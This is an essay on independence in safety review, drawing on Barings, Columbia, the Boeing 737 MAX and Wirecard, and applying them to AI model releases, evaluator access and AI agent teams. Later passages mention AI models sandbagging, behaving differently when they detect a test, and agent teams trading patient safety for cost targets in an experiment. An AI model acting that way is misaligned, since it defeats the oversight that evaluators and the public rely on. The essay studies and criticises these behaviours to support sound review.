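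How reversible a decision is mainly affects how much credential separation is needed. If a company can undo a decision quickly and cheaply, a reviewer who finds a fault the next day is still useful, even if she had no power to stop it. If the company can't undo it, she can only explain what went wrong. The less reversible the decision, the stronger the case for making it impossible to go ahead without the reviewer's key or signature.

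### What distance costs

According to IEEE, internal review gives access to staff who know the software. IEEE recommends it when nobody has specified a degree of independence and that knowledge matters more than objectivity. However, internal reviewers may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error, feel pressure from their peers to be lenient, and lose their budget when the project runs late.

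Outsiders can acquire much of this knowledge if they have time. NASA wants independent reviewers to start no later than the review of a system's requirements, long before there is finished code to test, so they can form their own understanding of the system while faults are still cheap to fix. An evaluator who gets a finished model a week before launch doesn't have time to do this, so she has to rely on the developer's understanding and may adopt its mistakes.

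After knowledge and time, the third problem with using outsiders is security. Each outsider who sees a model's internals or its unpatched weaknesses could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This could work, but if the developer chooses and runs the summarising system, the auditors are again reading a file the developer compiled.

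A good arrangement can often keep reviewers close enough to the work to know it well without giving the developer power over them, which would reduce their independence. Independence and knowledge therefore do not simply trade off against each other. In IEEE's scheme, integrated reviewers sit beside the developers and read their unfinished work, but another organisation manages them and controls their budget. Even classical reviewers have a close working relationship with the developers. Such arrangements cannot protect independence perfectly, because people who share an office for a year tend to become friends, and IEEE itself recognises that working side by side may reduce technical independence.

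A reviewer may be able to get closer to the work without the developer gaining any power over her, which is worth checking before accepting less separation. If she can't, the developer can use two reviewers, an insider who knows the system and an outsider who is free to contradict the insider.

### A spelling correction and a model release

An engineer at a retailer might correct a misspelt label in its app. An AI developer, by contrast, might plan to publish the weights of a frontier model, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy of it.

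| | Correcting the label | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a missed fault | Negligible | Possibly catastrophic |
| Motive to mislead | Hardly any | Strong: revenue, investors and rivals |
| Reversibility | The retailer can undo it in minutes | The developer cannot recall copies |
| Cost of distance | More than the change is worth | High, but small beside the possible harm |
| Role separation | Full | Full |
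| Process separation | Not needed | Full, with any missing evidence listed |
| Credential separation | Optional | Full |
| Principal separation | Not needed | Full |

A colleague's glance is enough for the label. If the company's software already refuses changes that only one person has approved, credential separation adds almost no work and there is no reason to switch it off. The risk is that a dangerous change gets treated as minor. Changing one line of the code that checks passwords is as quick as correcting a label, but it could let strangers into every customer's account. The retailer should therefore classify changes by what they could affect, not by their length, and should not let the author of a change decide alone that it is minor.

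Severity, motive and irreversibility all weigh in favor of the strictest profile. Brundage and colleagues' list of risks includes cyberattacks by people who misuse a model and harm from a model that pursues the wrong goal. Under IEEE's definitions, extensive financial or social loss counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, so the release would get a level of 3 or 4. The profile is demanding, since full process separation alone would require more than an AAL-1 audit, which relies on the company's information. A reviewer with a veto could also wrongly hold back a safe and useful model for months. That risk is a reason to make her explain her decision in writing and to let the developer correct factual errors, but not to let the developer overrule her.

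If the developer cannot arrange all this before the planned date, it could at first offer the model only through its own servers. It could then withdraw the model if a reviewer found a serious fault, though it could not undo harm users had already done with it. Credential separation would matter somewhat less during that period, provided the reviewer could still order a suspension. Process separation would matter just as much, because the reviewer needs a way to find a fault before she can order a suspension over it.

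The first review may also need to happen before the publication date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it, and they want audits to cover its use inside the company. Letting staff rely on a new model to write code or run experiments carries some of the same risks as releasing it, and developers often decide to do so without outside approval. The same steps apply to that decision. The developer may have less motive to mislead, because it has no launch to protect, and it can switch the model off, but it may not be able to undo what the model has already done to its systems.

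## Separating roles inside one organisation

Separating roles is usually the cheapest of the four separations, because an organisation can do it with the staff it already has. Accountants call it segregation of duties. They split a transaction among several people so that nobody can both do something wrong and hide it.

Suppose an AI developer buys some servers. One person proposes the purchase, a second approves it, a third pays, and a fourth records the payment. Someone else later compares the books with the bank statement. A model release can follow the same steps.

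| Step | Buying servers | Releasing a model | Risk if the same person also takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | An engineer asks for the servers | The product team asks to release a version | She approves her own request, whatever its merits |
| Approve | A manager accepts the price and supplier | A reviewer accepts the test results | She approves one thing and carries out another |
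| Execute | A clerk pays the supplier | A release engineer makes the version available | She diverts the money, or releases a different version, and falsifies the record |
| Record | A bookkeeper enters the payment | A log keeper notes what went out and when | She compares her own false entry with the evidence and declares that they match |

Separating roles catches many mistakes, because a bookkeeper who didn't make a payment may notice that the company has paid the same invoice twice. It also makes fraud difficult for one person acting alone. A dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and anyone she approaches may report her.

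Segregation of duties protects much less against people who agree to cheat together, and it may not protect at all against a superior they share. A finance director who wants a payment to go through can pressure the manager, the clerk and the bookkeeper, and the paperwork will still show each of them doing a separate job. A chief executive who wants a model released by Friday has the same power over the team that built it and the team that reviews it.

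### One trader with two jobs

Nick Leeson joined the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank, in 1992 as general manager and head trader. Barings also let him run the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. According to the inquiry's findings, which the finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, summarised in Parliament (Hansard, 1995), Leeson's unauthorised trading had lost more than £20 million by the end of 1993 and more than £200 million by the end of 1994. After the bank collapsed in February 1995, the total came to £827 million.

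Leeson put his losses in account 88888 and for a time covered them with fictitious transactions in the ledger, according to Zawya (2006). If he had not also controlled the back office, he would have needed someone there to make or overlook those entries.

Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office, but the bank did not act. About three quarters of the loss came after 1994. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Leeson ran up most of the 1995 losses in the final two weeks, when all the markets he had bet on turned against him. Barings could therefore have followed the advice months late and still avoided most of the loss.

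A new head of the back office might not have been enough, though, because that person would probably have reported to Leeson, the general manager. Managers in London also sent money to Singapore without checking the requests against known trades. They believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, against collateral of only about £31 million. They had little incentive to look harder. IIA Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, notes that the Singapore office at times seemed to earn as much as a fifth of the bank's published profits. Gordon Brown, then the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that senior executives' pay depended heavily on profits from this kind of trading.

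### The three lines model

Many large organisations arrange their internal checks in three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version of this model in 2020. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk, compliance or safety, who advise and monitor those managers and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. At an AI developer, the three lines might be the product team, the safety team and the internal auditors.

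The first two lines usually share a superior, even if it is only the chief executive, while internal auditors can report directly to the board without going through the chief executive.

At Barings the second line hardly worked, because the credit committee never formally considered the money going to Singapore. The third line did its job, since the auditors saw the problem and reported it. But auditors can only recommend, so even a correct finding has no effect unless managers or the board act on it.

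AI developers may have particular trouble separating the first two lines, because the people who know most about a model's safeguards are often those who built them. A safety team that designed a filter can still advise on it, as long as someone else tests it.

### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

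NASA had many safety staff, but the shuttle programme bought their services from the safety offices at NASA's space centres, and its budget determined how much safety work it could buy. Because the programme paid the people who checked it, they had no financial independence in IEEE's sense of the term.

Even the roles overlapped, with one manager at the Johnson Space Center holding four positions across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He advised the head of the shuttle programme on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch. The board pointed out that he was supposed to independently assess his own activities.

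The board wrote that cost and schedule pressures could "easily and unintentionally" influence the safety staff's deliberations. The safety staff could either approve the programme's analyses or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the foam strike asked for images of the damage, and the programme's managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it, and the safety staff at the meetings said very little.

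After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's other programmes. NASA set one up at headquarters, but the safety offices at its centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended funding them centrally. NASA had not done so when Columbia was lost.

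The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body allowed to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Separately, the headquarters safety office would get its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The board also wanted NASA to send Congress annual reports.

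The power over waivers probably mattered most, because a reviewer who checks compliance with a rule has little protection if the people under review can waive the rule. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA had identified 4,222 components or functions whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

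The board drew its evidence that such an arrangement works from the US Navy's submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies launches for the Air Force. Launches that Aerospace verified had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The gap suggests that verification helps, but the rockets and budgets may also have differed. Aerospace is also a separate corporation, so its record is evidence for using a separate organisation as well as for separating roles.

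The recommended authority would still have been part of NASA, and NASA's head could still have pressured it. But the head of an agency has other things to protect besides one programme's launch date. If an organisation can't avoid a shared superior, it can at least choose one who is less directly responsible for meeting the deadline.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it delegates part of this work to employees of the manufacturers. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress long encouraged this delegation. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, legally acted for the FAA when they checked designs against its rules, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

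Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published the committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

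The investigators obtained an internal survey that Boeing carried out in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions and does not establish that anyone applied pressure over MCAS. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on delegated staff.

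The committee's staff also documented four cases in which representatives had failed to serve the FAA's interests. In 2013, one agreed with a decision not to present MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that presenting it as new would add costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not deal with his concerns properly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

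Not all of this broke the FAA's rules. The 2016 case is the most instructive because the representative recognised the danger but raised it only with his employer. Role separation had put a competent person in the right place without ensuring that the FAA would learn what he knew.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made several changes to delegation:

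- Supervisors at makers of large aircraft may not interfere with delegated staff, and those who do face a civil penalty as individuals. Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, or as other duties that conflict with certification work.
- Delegated staff must report interference to a designated office in their company. That office investigates and must send its reports to the FAA.
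- The manufacturer still selects the staff, but the FAA may no longer let it approve them.
- The FAA must assign its own safety specialists to advise delegated staff who make findings on its behalf, and must audit each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years, according to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces.
- Congress removed an earlier requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" certain functions to manufacturers, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show.

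The advisers and the FAA's approval of staff are probably the most useful changes, because they give representatives a link to the regulator that does not go through their managers. The ban on interference is narrower than it looks, because a manager who quietly passes over an awkward engineer for promotion would be hard to catch under the words "blatant or egregious". Under the reporting rule, an employee is also supposed to tell her employer first, even if she fears retaliation. Boeing's representatives still work for Boeing, so the law restrains the shared superior but does not remove it.

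### Dividing work among AI agents

Developers now split work among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically in 12 tasks than a single agent running on the same kind of model. This gives reason to doubt that a team of agents will check itself as a well-run office does.

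To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. In the programming tasks, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message one another.

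The experiment measured how agents traded safety against a business goal in two tasks. In one, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 on average. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views and avoid misinformation, though the most popular articles were mostly false.

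Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's sepsis software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task did not reliably mean a small gap on the other.

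The researchers then tried to close the gap through mutual critique. They gave each coder its own reviewer, had coders review one another, and had the manager review everything. They also repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

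Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. The most reliable method was to name a lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
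|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead alone made a large difference on the sepsis task, except with Opus 4.1, the oldest model, where it made none. It made almost no difference on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on that task, but only 16% on the news task, where the effect could have been due to chance. The researchers randomised whether agents worked in teams or alone but only observed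 the behaviours, so the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

By 2001, NASA's shuttle programme no longer required its contractor to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, only within each subsystem. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that nobody in the programme's management was responsible for a complete picture of the risks.

These results support giving someone responsibility for the whole system and the authority to fix it. They provide little evidence about independence, because the safety lead was one of the coders, was appointed by the project manager, and ran on the same model as the rest. After it rewrote a colleague's file, it was also partly reviewing its own work. In the consulting task, an ethics lead sat outside the normal chain of command, and with Opus 4.1 the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. But the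 experiment did not include a comparison with an ethics lead inside the chain, so the benefit may have come from the lead's authority alone.

Software that treated every patient for sepsis would get the highest safety score, so a higher score is not always better. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, which is reasonable for measuring what changes in a team, but that choice isn't necessarily correct. They also tested only Claude models.

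### Questions for an internal safety team or board committee

The cases suggest four things to ask when a developer says that an internal team oversees safety.

| Subject | Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does the head of the team answer to anyone who is responsible for the release date? | She reports to the head of product, who summarises her findings for the board |
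| Budget | Who can cut the team's money, staff or computing time? | The product division buys reviews from the team when it wants them |
| Power to stop a release | What happens if the team objects, or has not finished by the planned date? | The release goes ahead unless the team can prove that the model is dangerous |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can dismiss, demote or reassign the head of the team, and on what grounds? | The chief executive can, without giving the board a reason |

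The third question should also cover exceptions. If the product team can waive a safety requirement, the safety team's veto has little effect. It also helps to ask who is responsible for the safety of the whole product, including any parts not clearly assigned to either of two teams.

A board committee needs to be independent of the chief executive, rather than of the product team. The chief executive's staff may write every paper the committee reads, so the committee should be able to meet the head of safety without other managers present and to pay for its own advice. No one should be able to dismiss the head of safety without the committee's approval.

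Written rules only partly answer these questions, because they don't show whether anyone dares to use the powers they grant. A better test is to ask when the team last delayed a release, who objected, and what happened to the person who insisted on the delay. If the team has never delayed a release, a reviewer can ask for an example of a disagreement the team lost.

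## Giving the review its own evidence and methods

A safety team with a secure budget and direct access to the board can still approve a dangerous model if the product team chose the evidence it reviewed. Process separation is meant to prevent this. It is easiest to check in six parts, because a developer can leave a reviewer free in five of them and still influence the result by controlling the sixth.

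| Part | What to check | What can go wrong if the developer controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who decides what the review must find out? | It asks whether staff followed the safety procedure, not whether the model is safe |
| Sample | Who picks the accounts, model versions or cases to examine? | It offers the version that behaves best |
| Evidence | Who supplies it, and does it reach the reviewer directly? | It leaves out, edits or forges documents |
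| Test | Who runs it, and on whose machines? | It repeats the test until the model passes |
| Timetable | Who sets the start and the deadline? | It sends the crucial file the night before |
| Interpretation | Who decides what the results mean? | It presents "no proof of danger" as "proof of safety" |

Most parts of a review leave records of who controlled them. A plan written before the tests shows who set the question, and an email header shows who sent a document. Evidence probably deserves the closest look, because a reviewer who chooses her own methods will still reach wrong conclusions if she applies them to forged documents.

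### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a payments company in the DAX 30, Germany's main share index. According to ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing from the trustee-managed escrow accounts where it had claimed to hold the money. The accounting firm EY, a separate company with no part in running Wirecard, had audited it for years.

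Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) presents the findings of investigators whom the German parliament appointed to examine EY's working papers. Wirecard had partner firms in Asia and the Middle East process some of its customers' card payments, and by 2014 this business brought in half of its revenue. From 2015, a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services, supposedly held money from the business in escrow accounts.

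EY asked the trustee, not a bank, to confirm the balances. The confirmations in its files for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and the investigators found no evidence that the trustee had sent them to EY directly. The escrow contracts gave Wirecard no right to see bank statements. According to Fortune (2020), the Singapore bank OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. EY might have needed the trustee's consent to ask the bank, but a refusal would have been a warning sign.

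EY came close to discovering Wirecard's fraud in 2016, when the trustee's first reply did not confirm €150 million that Wirecard had reported. According to the Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash", and that a second confirmation would surely come because the trustee handled these requests "in two departments". The trustee confirmed the money the same day in an email to Wirecard. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, later told a Munich court that he had forged bank statements and confirmations in the trustee's name in the years after 2016.

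Some of the confirmations looked suspicious even without a call to the bank. Rödl & Partner opened two dated 2 December 2016, using software standard on EY's computers. When they moved the mouse over the signature or the company stamp, the label "Oliver" appeared. In one file they could drag the signature around the page. The electronic stamps were from February 2017, more than two months after the date on the letters.

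Wirecard also had a good deal of control over the timetable. On 29 March 2017, EY warned that it would qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts unless it received enough evidence on more than 20 open questions, many of them about a whistleblower's allegations of fraud. It received mainly oral and written explanations from Wirecard's management board. A week after its warning, EY approved the accounts without qualification.

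EY's forensic specialists continued investigating the allegations but could not hold some of the agreed interviews. In April 2018 they wrote that they could neither confirm nor refute the allegations, though they had found transactions and connections that might support them. EY's own audit team treated this unresolved question as a clean result, recording no findings that affected the accounts.

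EY controlled much of its process. It set its own questions, wrote to every partner firm and brought in forensic specialists, which the investigators considered unusual for an ordinary audit. But the partners' invoices, screenshots, interviews and balance confirmations depended on the partners' honesty. The investigators suggested that EY could have asked the merchants whose payments the partners supposedly processed, and found no sign in the papers that it had tried.

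Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released* quotes EY blaming a "highly complex criminal network designed to deceive everyone". EY has a fair point that the fraud was hard to detect, since an auditor cannot assume that every document is forged. Its explanation is less persuasive about the balance confirmations, which auditors request from outsiders so that they need not take the company's word.

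Rödl & Partner gave no verdict on the audits as a whole, and their review process was only partly separate from EY's. They had a month, and read the files on sealed laptops in EY's Berlin office, on weekdays between eight and six. They did not check whether EY had handed over everything. They stated all this in their report, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023), which had legal powers to punish, found breaches of professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and barred the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. Seven other auditors avoided a decision by giving up their licences. The announcement did not name the firm, which The Independent identified as EY's German arm. It also did not specify which duties the auditors had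 breached, so it establishes misconduct but not that the missing bank confirmations were the reason for the penalties. The decision was open to appeal.

### What limited access lets an AI reviewer conclude

When evaluators test AI models, the developers often control the sample, the evidence, the test or the timetable, though forged documents such as bank letters are rarely a concern.

| Restriction | What the reviewer can still conclude | What she cannot rule out |
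|---|---|---|
| She can only send the model queries | How it responded to her prompts | It hid an ability or did badly on purpose |
| The developer chose the model version | How that version behaves | The version on sale behaves differently |
| She had only a few days | The faults she found exist | There are faults that take longer to find |
| The developer ran the tests | The developer's conclusion follows from its reported results | The developer ran the tests badly or left some out |

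These restrictions weaken a favourable finding much more than an unfavourable one. If a model explains how to make a weapon in response to a single query, that is enough to show that it can, but a reviewer who gets a thousand refusals still doesn't know what a better prompt would have produced.

A reviewer with query access can send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does, while one with internal access can also examine the model's weights and the calculations it performs as it answers. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites a warning from METR, an outside evaluator, that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Uuk argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging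 without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

The March 2026 draft EU rules that Uuk was commenting on would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights and have all the access that the developer's employees have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that might track the tests. The rules would protect the reviewer's methods as well as her evidence, because a developer that can read the test questions could adjust the model to answer them.

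Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, so a reviewer with only the protected version may not be able to tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. Uuk therefore wants the Commission to have two versions of the model, one without safeguards to find the upper limit of its abilities and one with them to find the risks that remain. Supplying only the unprotected version could also hurt the developer, because a frightening score on that version is weak evidence of what ordinary users can get from the finished product.

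Uuk reports that outside evaluators broadly agree that how thoroughly they can test a model depends closely on how long they have access to it. The draft rules set no minimum access period. This is a particular problem with capable models, which may behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators need time to design tests that the models are less likely to recognise.

An outsider can still check tests that the developer has run itself. According to an August 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, an assessor can repeat the tests, examine their design, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim of safety. The Forum acknowledges that a review of the design cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran a test, and that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.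 An assessor who has only read documents should therefore not claim to have confirmed the results.

### Choosing the tests without controlling the machines

An evaluator can fully control an evaluation's questions and still depend on someone else to run it. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI framework for such cases, naming it after its four dimensions of power, access, adequacy and independence. The framework divides power into design authority, which is control over what the evaluation tests and how it scores the results, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs.

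The other three dimensions concern what that power allows. Access covers the terms on which others provide resources, such as how long the resources last and who can withdraw them. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the model. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

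The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three of the researchers coded every project separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-led | African-led | 2 | High |
| African-led | Partial | 1 | Partial |
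| African-led | External | 3 | Partial |
| Partial | External | 1 | Minimal |
| External | External | 3 | None in one project, not assessed in two |
| African-led | None used | 2 | Assessed only for written critique or analysis |

The two projects with high independence were modest. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition on computers paid for by a foundation grant, and a South African team called SAfriSenti used its institution's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Uhura, a set of test questions in African languages, was less independent. African researchers designed it and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI supplied free credits for the work. A company that supplies credits can end an evaluation of its own model by not renewing them.

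Hospitals can have a limited role in an evaluation even when it needs little computing power. In one study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who ran the whole evaluation on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The researchers attribute the hospitals' limited role to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

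Adan and colleagues found that design authority alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the result follows partly from their definitions, which count evaluators who control the design as only partially independent if someone else can withdraw the infrastructure. They also acknowledge that their twelve projects, found through public documents, are not a representative sample. The more informative result may be that African teams lacked full control of the infrastructure in four of the six projects where they both designed an evaluation and tested models with it.

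The researchers also examined three joint testing exercises that an international network of government AI institutes carried out in 2024 and 2025. They coded the roles of ten institutes in each exercise, which gave 29 records because one institute missed the last exercise. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the three. Canada's case suggests that a shortage of money does not fully explain this, though either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may have left out some of their work.

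Control of the scoring tools mattered in the July 2025 exercise, where automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Staff at Kenya's institute knew Kiswahili and were best placed to notice errors in it, but they had little control over the tools, which belonged to the lead institute. The records do not show that this arrangement caused the errors.

### Security, secrets and cost

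Developers have reasons to keep some of this control. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only "the minimum information necessary", and only after they have shown they can keep it safe. A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and repeating a developer's tests may reveal its trade secrets. Repeating the tests also takes a lot of time and computing power, and the Forum reports that developers often struggle to supply a near-identical version of the model with full records of the original tests.

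The security argument is the strongest of these, because a developer cannot get stolen weights back. But it mostly concerns where and how a reviewer sees the evidence, not whether she sees it, so the on-site access that Brundage and colleagues suggest may resolve it. How much cost should count depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. The trade-secret argument is harder for outsiders to judge, because the developer knows best what would help a rival and also gains from exaggerating the risk.

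The phrase "minimum information necessary" also leaves open who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, the reviewer has lost control of her evidence, however good the developer's reasons are. Kalkar and colleagues propose taking that decision away from both. Before testing, the evaluator would write a plan setting out the question, the model version, the methods, the evidence she needed and how long she needed it. An oversight body would check that her requests were proportionate to the question and the risk. If the company objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

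They borrow parts of this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers who request data from large online platforms to show that they need it, and lets the platforms propose other data instead. No such body or arbitrator yet exists for most AI evaluations. A reviewer can still adopt the written plan on her own, which at least gives readers a record of what she asked for and did not get.

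Even a good procedure will leave gaps in the evidence, sometimes when no one means to hide anything. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Michigan unemployment agency that relied on an outside developer to answer requests for data from its software. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible and complete data in time, which delayed later audits. This is one more reason to allow a finding of "insufficient evidence", as Kalkar and colleagues propose, so that reports separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess because information was missing.

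The finding can be unfair to a developer that has withheld something for a sound security reason, and a timid reviewer could use it to avoid every hard judgement. A reviewer can reduce both risks by naming the missing evidence, explaining why the conclusion depends on it and stating what would fill the gap. The security reason may well justify withholding the material, but it doesn't make the model any safer, so it is not a reason to pass the model.

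Wirecard shows how powerful a finding of insufficient evidence can be and how easily an auditor can give it up. EY dropped its threat in 2017, but on 18 June 2020 Wirecard reported that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion, according to BTW Media. Four days later, Wirecard's board conceded that the money probably did not exist.

The finding hurt Wirecard because investors and lenders expected audited accounts. An AI developer may face no such pressure, so the developer, or whoever requires the review, should decide before testing begins what happens if the evidence falls short. For example, the developer could delay the release or limit it to a small group of users.

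## Testing whether reviewers share the same errors

Two reviewers can choose their own evidence and methods, have no connection to each other or to the developer, and still overlook the same fault. Such reviewers are organisationally independent, which anyone can check from contracts and reporting lines. They are statistically independent only if one reviewer missing a fault makes the other no more or less likely to miss it. Someone has to measure statistical independence because contracts can't guarantee it.

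Shared errors usually have innocent causes. Two reviewers may have learned from the same textbooks, misread the same ambiguous specification or worked among the same colleagues, and some faults are hard for anyone to see. Relying on the same evidence has the same effect. For example, two auditors who trusted the same forged bank letter would both have missed Wirecard's fraud.

### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

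Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability p. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if they are statistically independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that a fault gets past both of them is:

> p² + r·p(1 − p)

We can see why by scoring each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 if both miss and 0 otherwise, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. That average equals the product of the separate averages, p × p, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, each √(p(1 − p)), or r·p(1 − p).

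| Correlation (r) | Both miss, if each misses 10% of faults | Both miss, if each misses 1% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At r = 0.3, joint misses are 3.7 times as common as under independence for the weaker pair and about 31 times as common for the better pair. At the same r, assuming independence therefore underestimates joint misses by a larger factor when the reviewers are better.

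The formula covers only two reviewers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of reviewers do not determine how often three or more all fail together. All 67 AI models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems. With three reviewers, it is still better to count the faults that all three miss than to calculate the number from pairs.

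### Estimating the correlation from planted faults

To estimate r, someone other than the reviewers plants (or "seeds") known faults in a piece of work, and the reviewers check it separately. Each fault then falls into one of four groups: both found it (a), only the first reviewer did (b), only the second did (c), or neither did (d). The estimate is:

> r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

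*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment with 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model, in a fresh session, found 56 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models found 35 of the same errors and missed 65 of the same errors, so r is about 0.31. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors.

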